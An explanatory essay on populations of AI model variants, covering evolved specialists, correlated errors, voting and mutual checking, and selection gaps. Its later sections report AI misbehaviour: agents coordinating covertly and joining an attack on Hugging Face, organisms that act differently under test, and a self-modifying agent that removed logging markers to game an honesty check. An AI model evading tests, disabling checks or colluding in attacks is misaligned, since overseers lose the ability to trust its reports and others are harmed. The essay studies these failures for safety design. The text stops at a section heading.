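Generalists don't always catch up with specialists. In chess, specialised programs have beaten the best human players for decades, while language models are "barely at the novice level", according to a blog post by jonathan (2026). The post's explanation is that the models lose track of the board and so make illegal moves. A language model wrote part of the post, so it isn't strong evidence, but the invalid orders in Diplomacy look like a milder form of the same problem.

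### How AC/DC evolves models and tasks together

The A, B and C example assumes that the developer already has useful specialists. Dai and colleagues, whose merging method appeared earlier, built a system to discover them. It is called AC/DC, for Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities, and it evolves a population of models alongside the tasks that test them. It starts with three fine-tuned versions of one base model, usually a general assistant, a programmer and a mathematician. In each of 50 generations:

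1. The program merges and mutates parents to produce eight new models.
2. It tests them on up to 250 tasks and records each model's results as a list of ones and zeros, called a skill vector.
3. A judge model reads a few of each new model's answers, and the program discards models that produce gibberish.
4. A form of Dominated Novelty Search chooses which models to keep, up to 16.

Every five generations, a larger model with 72 billion weights writes new tasks, each with an answer and a short scoring program. It makes a task harder if most models passed it, makes it easier if most failed, or writes an entirely new one. The system rejects tasks that are too similar to old ones and tasks that no model can solve. About 1,000 tasks survived and about as many did not. Three reviewers checked 47 of the tasks and judged 97.8 per cent of them correct and 68.9 per cent unlike those in standard tests.

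The selection rule fixes a weakness of the original Dominated Novelty Search, which can keep a useless model just because it is different. AC/DC gives a model credit only for solving tasks that a higher-scoring model fails, with more credit for harder tasks. Suppose there are five equally hard tasks. The best model solves tasks 1 to 4, a second solves tasks 1 to 3, and a third solves only task 5. The second model gets no credit, because the best model solves all the same tasks. The third is kept because it is the only one that solves task 5. A model that solves nothing also gets no credit, even though it is very different from the best model.

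At the end, the program picks a team of three or eight from the roughly 80 models it has saved, choosing those that together solve the most generated tasks. The whole process takes about 324 hours of graphics-processor time, or four hours per saved model.

### Eight variants against eight attempts by one model

Dai and colleagues judged the teams mainly by their coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly:

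Coverage = (1/*Q*) Σ (*x*₁ = *y* or *x*₂ = *y* or … or *x*ₙ = *y*)

The sum runs over all *Q* questions, where *x*ᵢ is model *i*'s answer and *y* is the right answer. The bracket is one if any of the *n* models is right and zero otherwise. If there are four questions, and one model gets questions 1 and 2 right while another gets 2 and 3 right, each scores 50 per cent, but their combined coverage is 75 per cent.

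Adding a model can never lower coverage, so even a poor one may raise it by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, four models that each choose a different option have perfect coverage even if they are all guessing. The researchers therefore removed the options from four of their eight tests and had a judge model mark the free-form answers. The tests covered general knowledge, science, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

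Repeated attempts by a single model also raise coverage, so the most useful control is the general starting model, sampled eight times with some randomness. The table gives average percentage coverage over the eight tests. The third column is for the three starting models, with eight attempts shared among them.

| Model family | One model, 8 attempts | Three starting models, 8 attempts | Eight evolved variants | Larger model, 1 attempt |
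|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 71.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.3 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 53.3 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 69.1 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 60.9 |

The evolved variants beat the larger models, which had 67 to 235 billion weights, by 10.2 points on average. However, the larger models had only one attempt per question. Eight attempts by one small, unevolved model beat them by 8.2 points, so about four-fifths of the advantage came from repeated attempts and only a fifth from having different variants.

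Eight variants also beat GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, by 3.0 points on average, while teams of three trailed it by 4.5 points. GPT-4o also had only one attempt.

The variants scored 2.0 points higher on average than eight attempts by one model. They scored a point lower with Qwen2, but 0.6 points higher with Qwen2.5, 1.5 higher with Qwen3 and 7.0 higher with DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the average gain would be only 0.4 points. The average gain was statistically significant across the four families, but the researchers repeated the full process only once, for Qwen2.5. The two runs differed by seven points on one mathematics test, which alone would shift the overall average by more than Qwen2.5's gain.

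In a fifth family, Llama 3, eight evolved variants had a coverage of only 61.4 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for eight attempts by one model. Dai and colleagues reported this in an appendix and explained that the Llama starting models merged badly, producing many gibberish models early on. Including Llama 3 would cut the average gain from 2.0 points to 0.8.

The DeepSeek result suggests that specialists are worth having when the general model is weak at a task. DeepSeek's general model covered only 35 per cent of the harder mathematics test after eight attempts, while the evolved variants, which had a mathematics specialist among their ancestors, reached 64 per cent. Qwen3's general model already covered 95 per cent of that test, so a specialist had little to add. If this pattern holds more widely, specialists will become less useful as general models improve, except on tasks that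 general models still do badly.

The comparison with the three starting models weakens the case for evolution more than the case for variety. With three attempts each, a team of three evolved variants beat the starting models by 4.0 points on average. But with eight attempts divided among them, the starting models beat the eight evolved variants in three of the four families. Using a few existing specialists several times may therefore work as well as evolving new ones. The Qwen3 result depends on a single programming test, on which the starting models scored 95.4 and the variants 86.0. The variants were slightly ahead on the other seven tests. The researchers object that someone had to choose how to divide the eight attempts, and that a developer can't find 80 complementary specialists ready-made.

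The variants specialised to some extent. On a test of about 14 academic subjects, one variant was best at biology, another did well in business and computer science, and a third answered chemistry questions that no other member of the population could. When one model took the test repeatedly, its profile across subjects stayed almost the same. However, some of the variants' successes came simply from brevity. The evolutionary process cut answers off at 512 tokens, which favoured brief models, and brevity also helped on tests with a length limit.

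With Qwen2, choosing models only by their scores, instead of selecting for different skills, reduced the coverage of an eight-member team from 69.0 to 67.8 per cent on seven of the tests. Removing all the special components, including mutation and the gibberish filter, reduced coverage to 62.0 per cent.

### Choosing one answer from eight

Coverage measures what a team could achieve if someone always recognised the right answer, but a user with eight conflicting answers still has to pick one. In the A, B and C example, the developer sorted tasks before any work began. Choosing among finished answers is the same problem at a later stage, and it takes more compute because all eight models have to run.

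Dai and colleagues tried three methods of choosing among answers. For multiple-choice questions, a judge model compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For mathematics, a judge saw all the answers at once. For programming, another model gave each answer a score.

These methods missed many correct answers. On the two mathematics and two programming tests, the eight Qwen3 variants had an average coverage of 92.9 per cent, but the chosen answers were right only 85.8 per cent of the time. On one of the programming tests, the accuracy of the chosen answers was almost 12 points below coverage.

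The variants' lead over larger models nearly disappeared. Over the four main families it fell from 10.2 points to 0.8, and the published average, which appears to include Llama 3, is slightly negative. Against GPT-4o, a lead of 3.0 points became a deficit of 7.2. (An appendix gives a lower score for GPT-4o that would make the deficit only 1.8 points, but that score seems to be copied from the coverage results.)

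The advantage over one model with eight attempts held up better, at 2.0 points across the same four families. Again, nearly all of it came from DeepSeek, which gained 7.9 points. Qwen2 and Qwen3 gained half a point or less, and Qwen2.5 lost 0.8.

How hard it is to choose the best result depends on the work. A programmer can often run a program to see whether it passes the tests, so a varied team could achieve much of its coverage. But nobody can run a negotiation eight times with the same client and keep the best result. In diplomacy, the developer has to choose before acting, so coverage is a poor guide to how well the negotiation will go.

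### Specialists made from instructions and notes

If different weights add so little, a developer might do as well by giving one model different roles. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPEC, a system that automates this approach. ASPEC's specialists all use the same language model, which was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in most tests. Each specialist has its own instructions and a memory of lessons from past questions.

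The specialists evolve in two stages. First, a language model called the architect works through training questions and creates specialists as it needs them. For each one, it drafts three versions of an identity and a list of working principles, and a judge model picks among them. The architect can also combine two specialists or delete one. The program keeps up to five specialists, balancing high scores against variety. In the second stage, these specialists answer more training questions, adding a lesson to their memory after each one. When a similar question comes up, the program retrieves the relevant lessons.

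One lineage began with separate roles for electromagnetism, linear algebra, optics and mechanics. The architect combined these into specialists in thermodynamics and wave optics, and then into a single physicist. The physicist's memory included a reminder to check that the given numbers are physically possible before applying a formula. Combining roles produces broader specialists, so the process moved partway back towards a generalist.

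When the system is in use, a small neural network decides whether to keep the current team for the next question or have the architect design a new one. The scores below are percentages, all obtained with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SciCode consists of programming problems from scientific research.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | GPQA | SciCode |
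|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 24.0 |
| Five attempts, majority vote | 75.1 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 57.1 | 25.2 |
| A role from a fixed list | 72.4 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 23.5 |
| EvoAgent (evolved roles) | 75.9 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 61.5 | 24.8 |
| AFlow (one evolved procedure) | 76.5 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 61.3 | 24.3 |
| ASPEC | 77.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 62.8 | 26.6 |

ASPEC beat the model alone by about four points on average and beat a majority vote by about two. Its clearest gain was on GPQA, where it answered about 23 more of the 359 questions correctly than the model alone. It beat EvoAgent there by only about five questions, which could be luck. Simply telling the model to act as a physicist or chemist added only about one point on GPQA.

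ASPEC also cost less than AFlow. Training for GPQA cost $1.38 rather than $20.14, and answering the test questions cost $0.88 rather than $1.58. When Vu and colleagues removed the specialists, accuracy on GPQA fell from 62.8 to 57.4 per cent and the cost of the test rose to $2.26, because the architect built larger teams of generalists to compensate. Removing only the memory lowered accuracy to 61.4 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the instructions.

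More specialists did not always help. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent with a limit of one specialist and 60.9 per cent with a limit of ten. Vu and colleagues explain that ten specialists each get less practice and so accumulate fewer lessons. Dividing the work therefore has a drawback when the members of a population learn from experience, but not when they are stored copies of a model.

It isn't clear how specialised these specialists were. In one experiment, the researchers used only specialists trained on one subject to solve problems in another, for instance mathematics specialists on programming problems. They did as well as the full system or slightly better. If the gains came from knowledge of a subject, they should have been much smaller in a different one. The specialists' instructions probably contained good general advice about reasoning, which a developer could also give to a single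 generalist.

The choice of model mattered more than the specialist roles. On GPQA, ASPEC raised Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 45.6 to 53.5 per cent, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 56.3 per cent without specialists. A developer using Llama would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by adding ASPEC, and would have gained the most by doing both.

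## Whether variety protects against failure

The experiments so far judged varied populations by how well they perform. Another argument for variety is safety. Copies share every flaw, so they can all fail at once, and an attacker who finds a message that makes one copy misbehave can send it to the rest. Variants with different flaws are less likely to fail at the same time. Critics call reliance on one design a *monoculture*, after fields planted with a single strain, where one disease can destroy the whole crop.

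Variety helps if the danger is that all the systems fail at once. But a developer with 20 designs also has 20 chances to produce a dangerous one.

### Twenty copies and twenty variants

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw that the developer's tests miss. With 20 copies of one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 20 are flawed; otherwise none are. With 20 variants whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2 per cent, but the chance that all 20 are flawed is 0.01^20, which is practically zero. The expected number of flawed systems is 0.2 in both cases.

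Which arrangement is safer depends on how many flawed systems it takes to cause harm.

| Flawed systems needed | Chance with 20 copies | Chance with 20 independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 11 (a majority) | 1% | practically zero |

Variety almost eliminates the risk of approving a bad payment if the 20 systems vote on it, because a majority of them would have to be flawed. But when one system can do the damage alone, for example by deleting a company's only database, variety makes that damage 18 times as likely.

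In a third kind of case, harm is proportional to the number of flawed systems. Suppose each system advises a twentieth of the users, and a flawed one gives its users bad advice. On average, 1 per cent of users get bad advice whether the systems are copies or variants. Copies carry a small chance that everyone gets bad advice, while variants carry a larger chance that some users do, usually a twentieth of them. A developer might still prefer variants because a small failure is easier to notice and repair, but then the harm isn't strictly proportional.

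The example favours variety in two ways. It gives each variant the same 1 per cent chance of a flaw as the single design, although the developer has to divide the testing among 20 variants. It also assumes that flaws arise independently. If half of each variant's risk instead comes from something they all share, such as a base model, the chance of a flawed majority is about 0.5 per cent, so variety halves that risk instead of almost eliminating it. The chance that at least one variant is flawed is about 10 per cent, still ten times the 1 per cent chance for copies.

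### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers used variety to protect against failure long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority's output counts as correct. If each of three versions fails on one in 1,000 inputs, and the failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

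Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on a million further tests and compared its output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment at another institute.

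Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two tests.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. All the shared faults the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities, so having different backgrounds didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes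 in the same places. Another possible explanation was that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

Voting can still help. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. The experiment undermined the practice of multiplying failure rates together to calculate the reliability of a group. Knight and Leveson limited the result to their one small application. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

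For very reliable systems, nobody can check by testing whether versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs, and confirming that would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. Cost also discouraged people from writing several versions, since three cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again.

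### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It excludes other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
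|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But question writers try to include at least one wrong option that looks right, so some of the agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. This makes little difference to someone who relies on a vote, because the models are wrong together whatever the reason.

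Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The researchers' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 13 percentage points more of their wrong answers than two average models do. A developer who combines the best models from several companies may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

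Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is how often two models agree, and *c*ₑ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of questions right, with four options per question. By chance they would both be right on 81 per cent of the questions and share a wrong answer on another 0.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

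The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither shows that the trend continues among today's leading models. Newer evidence is consistent with the trend, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

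These studies all measured wrong answers to exam-style questions. A dangerous flaw, such as a tendency to deceive users, might be shared across models more or less often than a mistake about Colombian law. The worked example depends on how strongly dangerous flaws are correlated across models, which none of these studies measured.

### What correlated errors do to a vote

The Colombian benchmark also tested a vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. The weakness of individual models probably doesn't explain the majority's result on its own, because 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98 per cent of questions if their errors were independent.

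A standard formula, which appears in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), estimates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Twenty voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about seven independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.9, and adding more voters could not raise that above two. The formula describes how much a vote's result varies by chance, so it doesn't directly give the vote's accuracy. A vote can work well despite a high correlation if the wrong answers are scattered over many options, because the right answer may then get the most votes without a majority. The results from Kim and colleagues and from the Colombian benchmark suggest that wrong answers often aren't scattered.

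*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model to decide how prediction markets had turned out. Each model was right about 82 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, but the actual vote did worse. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three together were worth only about 1.4 independent voters. A typical cause of shared errors was ambiguous or misleading evidence that the models had retrieved, and having different weights does little to help when every variant reads the same bad source.

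*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. Li and Hai estimated the correlations between the models' errors from half of the cases, then predicted the loss from committees' mistakes on the other half. Predictions that included the correlations explained 96.7 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0 per cent for predictions that assumed independent errors. In their mathematical model, shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote from falling below a certain level, however many members vote.

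The number of votes needed for approval also matters, since wrongly approving something may be much worse than wrongly rejecting it. Setting that number by how harmful each mistake would be, instead of always using a majority, reduced Li and Hai's measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50, even when the calculation assumed independence.

Correlations between pairs don't fully describe a group, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves. Suppose two teams, each with members A, B and C, answer the same four questions:

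| Question | Wrong in the first team | Wrong in the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | nobody | C |

In both teams, each member is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But a majority vote is wrong on three questions in the first team and only one in the second. The first team always has at least one member with the right answer, while the second has none on question 1. A developer who wants to know whether 20 variants are likely to fail together has to test the whole group, because the average similarity between pairs isn't enough to tell.

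### Monoculture in hiring

Correlated judgments can also cause harm when nobody takes a vote. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that competing firms can make worse hires overall if they all use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, every firm does too, whereas separate judgments would give that person several chances.

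Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). If all the firms used one ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models therefore spread interviews much more widely than using one model would, but far less widely than random rankings would. Some of that 20 per cent may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them everywhere wasn't a mistake.

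All three cases have the same number of interviews and differ only in how these are distributed, much like the bad advice in the worked example. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit on the total loss in its model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. It left open how harmful monoculture is in other models of hiring markets.

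### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from different companies both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe an iPhone case. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

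*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study lacked a proper comparison. The study's baseline was random pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent already had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. A revised version of the original paper acknowledges that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

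The critics also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers about time and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, alongside many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried. They found that changing the instructions reliably increased variety, which suggests that a developer can get some variety without training new models.

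Neither paper compared the models with people. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett did so in a 2025 study of creative tasks and found that language models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did. This is a reason to doubt that a mixed group of models will supply very different ideas. It is weaker evidence about safety, because giving similar creative answers, such as comparing time to a river, isn't a failure.

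### Variants that check one another

Variety might be more useful for catching errors than for outvoting them. Suppose one model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and gets 20 wrong. A second, equally accurate model answers them too, and a person checks every disagreement. An error goes unnoticed only if both models choose the same wrong option. In the table below, the correlated variant is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong (an invented figure). When both are wrong, they choose the same option 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm.

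| Checker | Errors that pass unnoticed | Correct answers questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that always gives the same answers | 20 | 0 |
| Correlated variant | 6 | 10 |
| Independent variant | 1.3 | 16 |

Even a strongly correlated variant catches most of the errors here. The independent variant catches more but also raises more false alarms, so a person has more disagreements to settle.

Having systems check one another can also reverse the result for harm that one system can cause alone. Suppose that each of the 20 variants needs another variant's approval before any dangerous action, and that sound checkers always refuse while flawed ones always agree. Harm then requires a flawed variant with a flawed checker. If each variant checks one other, the chance of at least one such pair is about 20 × 0.01², or 0.2 per cent. For 20 copies the chance stays at 1 per cent, because a flawed copy's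 checker has the same flaw. If half of the variants' risk comes from a shared source, their chance rises to about 0.55 per cent, still lower than for copies.

Engineers have used disagreement between programs as a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs depended on having a safe way to stop.

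Language models judge one another less reliably than the assumption about sound checkers suggests. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a more accurate large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct and the right answer as wrong.

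Models with shared ancestry tend to agree even more often when they are wrong. Two Llama models, one of them built on a related text-only model, chose the same option on 97 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, compared with 60 per cent for an average pair. Most of the populations described so far consist of variants of one base model, so they may resemble this pair more than the average one. A developer who wants variants to check one another should probably take the checkers from a different base model. That doesn't guarantee different errors, because a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

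Most of the benefit of debates between models seems to come from the final vote, not from the exchange of arguments, according to earlier research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. This could help when one model has a correct argument that the others can verify, but a checker may find a bad argument convincing for the same reasons that the model that made it did.

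Contact between systems can itself cause them to fail together. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate during a test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents involved ran on more than one model. About 95 per cent were instances of an internal research model and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also attributes the incident to a combination of models.

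Agents that exchange plans don't fail independently, even if their weights differ, so a developer who relies on variety also needs to control what the variants can send one another. In its investigation, METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to review most of the records, and it warns that these reviewers often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. Most of those agents ran on the other model, so different weights did not ensure independent judgment. METR thinks better instructions could partly correct this.

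## The gap between what is selected and what is wanted

The argument for keeping many variants assumed that developers can measure success well enough to choose among them. But selection acts on the score, whatever the developer meant it to measure. A variant that gets a high score without doing the intended work leaves as many descendants as one that gets the same score by doing it well.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

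*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs or simulated creatures surprised them. In one, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault, because falling gave them a high speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

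Correcting a score can create another gap. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This produced a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot up and toppled head first, which raised its lowest block high in the air without a jump.

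Evolved software repairs can also pass tests without fixing the program. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it on a broken sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

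Lehman and colleagues think this kind of gap is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Their collection can't show how common it is, because they chose the accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising. They also report that the researchers could usually fix the score once they noticed the problem. A language model that gives slightly too much weight to pleasing its users is much harder to notice than a falling tower.

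### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests

Charles Ofria's account is the most relevant to safety testing. He studied how simulated organisms cope with frequent mutation. The organisms were small self-copying programs that ran faster, and so replicated faster, if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to hold replication rates constant so he could study the effects of mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

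Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and it could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

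These programs were far too simple to plan a deception. The test deleted the fast mutants it could detect, so the only fast mutants left were those it couldn't. In the same way, a developer who repeatedly deletes AI variants for misbehaving in a test could breed variants that behave well only in that test.

### What a clean test result leaves open

Tests of behaviour show what a variant does, but often not why. In another of the accounts, neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so these networks could succeed just by reversing their last response. Their choices were correct, and the researchers found the trick only by looking inside the networks. The trick stopped working once the researchers put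 the objects in random order.

Tests also miss rare failures. If a variant fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. A variant that passes 3,000 trials could therefore still fail about once in 1,000 requests, or about 1,000 times a day if it handles a million requests daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call such evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and argue that it is a poor way to rule out rare catastrophes.

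In a population, every new generation needs its own trials, because any mutation or merge can introduce a flaw that the parents didn't have.

### How a hidden flaw spreads

Suppose that 70 per cent of a large population is sound and that three flaws each affect a different 10 per cent. The test detects the first flaw, and variants with it leave half as many offspring as sound variants. The test misses the other two. The second flaw has no effect on the score, while the third raises it, so variants with the third flaw leave 20 per cent more offspring than sound ones. All variants pass on their traits exactly, without new mutations.

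| Generation | Sound | Detected flaw | Missed flaw, no effect on score | Missed flaw that raises the score | All flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 23.7% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 49.3% | under 0.1% | 7.0% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 15.1% | practically zero | 2.2% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

The test results improve throughout. At the start, the test finds a flaw in one variant out of ten. After ten generations it finds almost none, although half the population is now flawed. A stricter version of the same test would remove the detected flaw sooner but would not affect the other two.

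The flaw with no effect on the score doesn't spread. It stays at one variant for every seven sound ones, and its share of the population falls only because another flaw is taking over. In a small population, chance could also raise or lower its share. So the main danger comes from flaws that the test misses and the score rewards, and how serious that danger is depends on how common such flaws are in real AI systems.

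### An agent that disabled a check

Zhang and colleagues found such a gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. They had noticed that when an agent's record of earlier steps became very long, its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to make up tool use, writing out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, the made-up result listed six tests as passed.

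The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds to select agents that didn't imitate tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations and another for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was its average across the three tasks.

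Agent 96 scored 1.67 through real improvements in its lineage, such as better logging and an attempt to remove invented results from the text. Agent 114 had only two modifications in its lineage and scored a perfect 2.0 by no longer writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check couldn't detect imitations without the markers, and the original problem remained.

This was a single run with three tasks per agent, so it is weak evidence of how often agents game their scores. But the score was meant to measure honesty, and the agent that gamed it outscored the best one that didn't. Because high scorers are more likely to become parents, continued selection would have favoured agent 114's descendants.

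### Safety lost while agents improved

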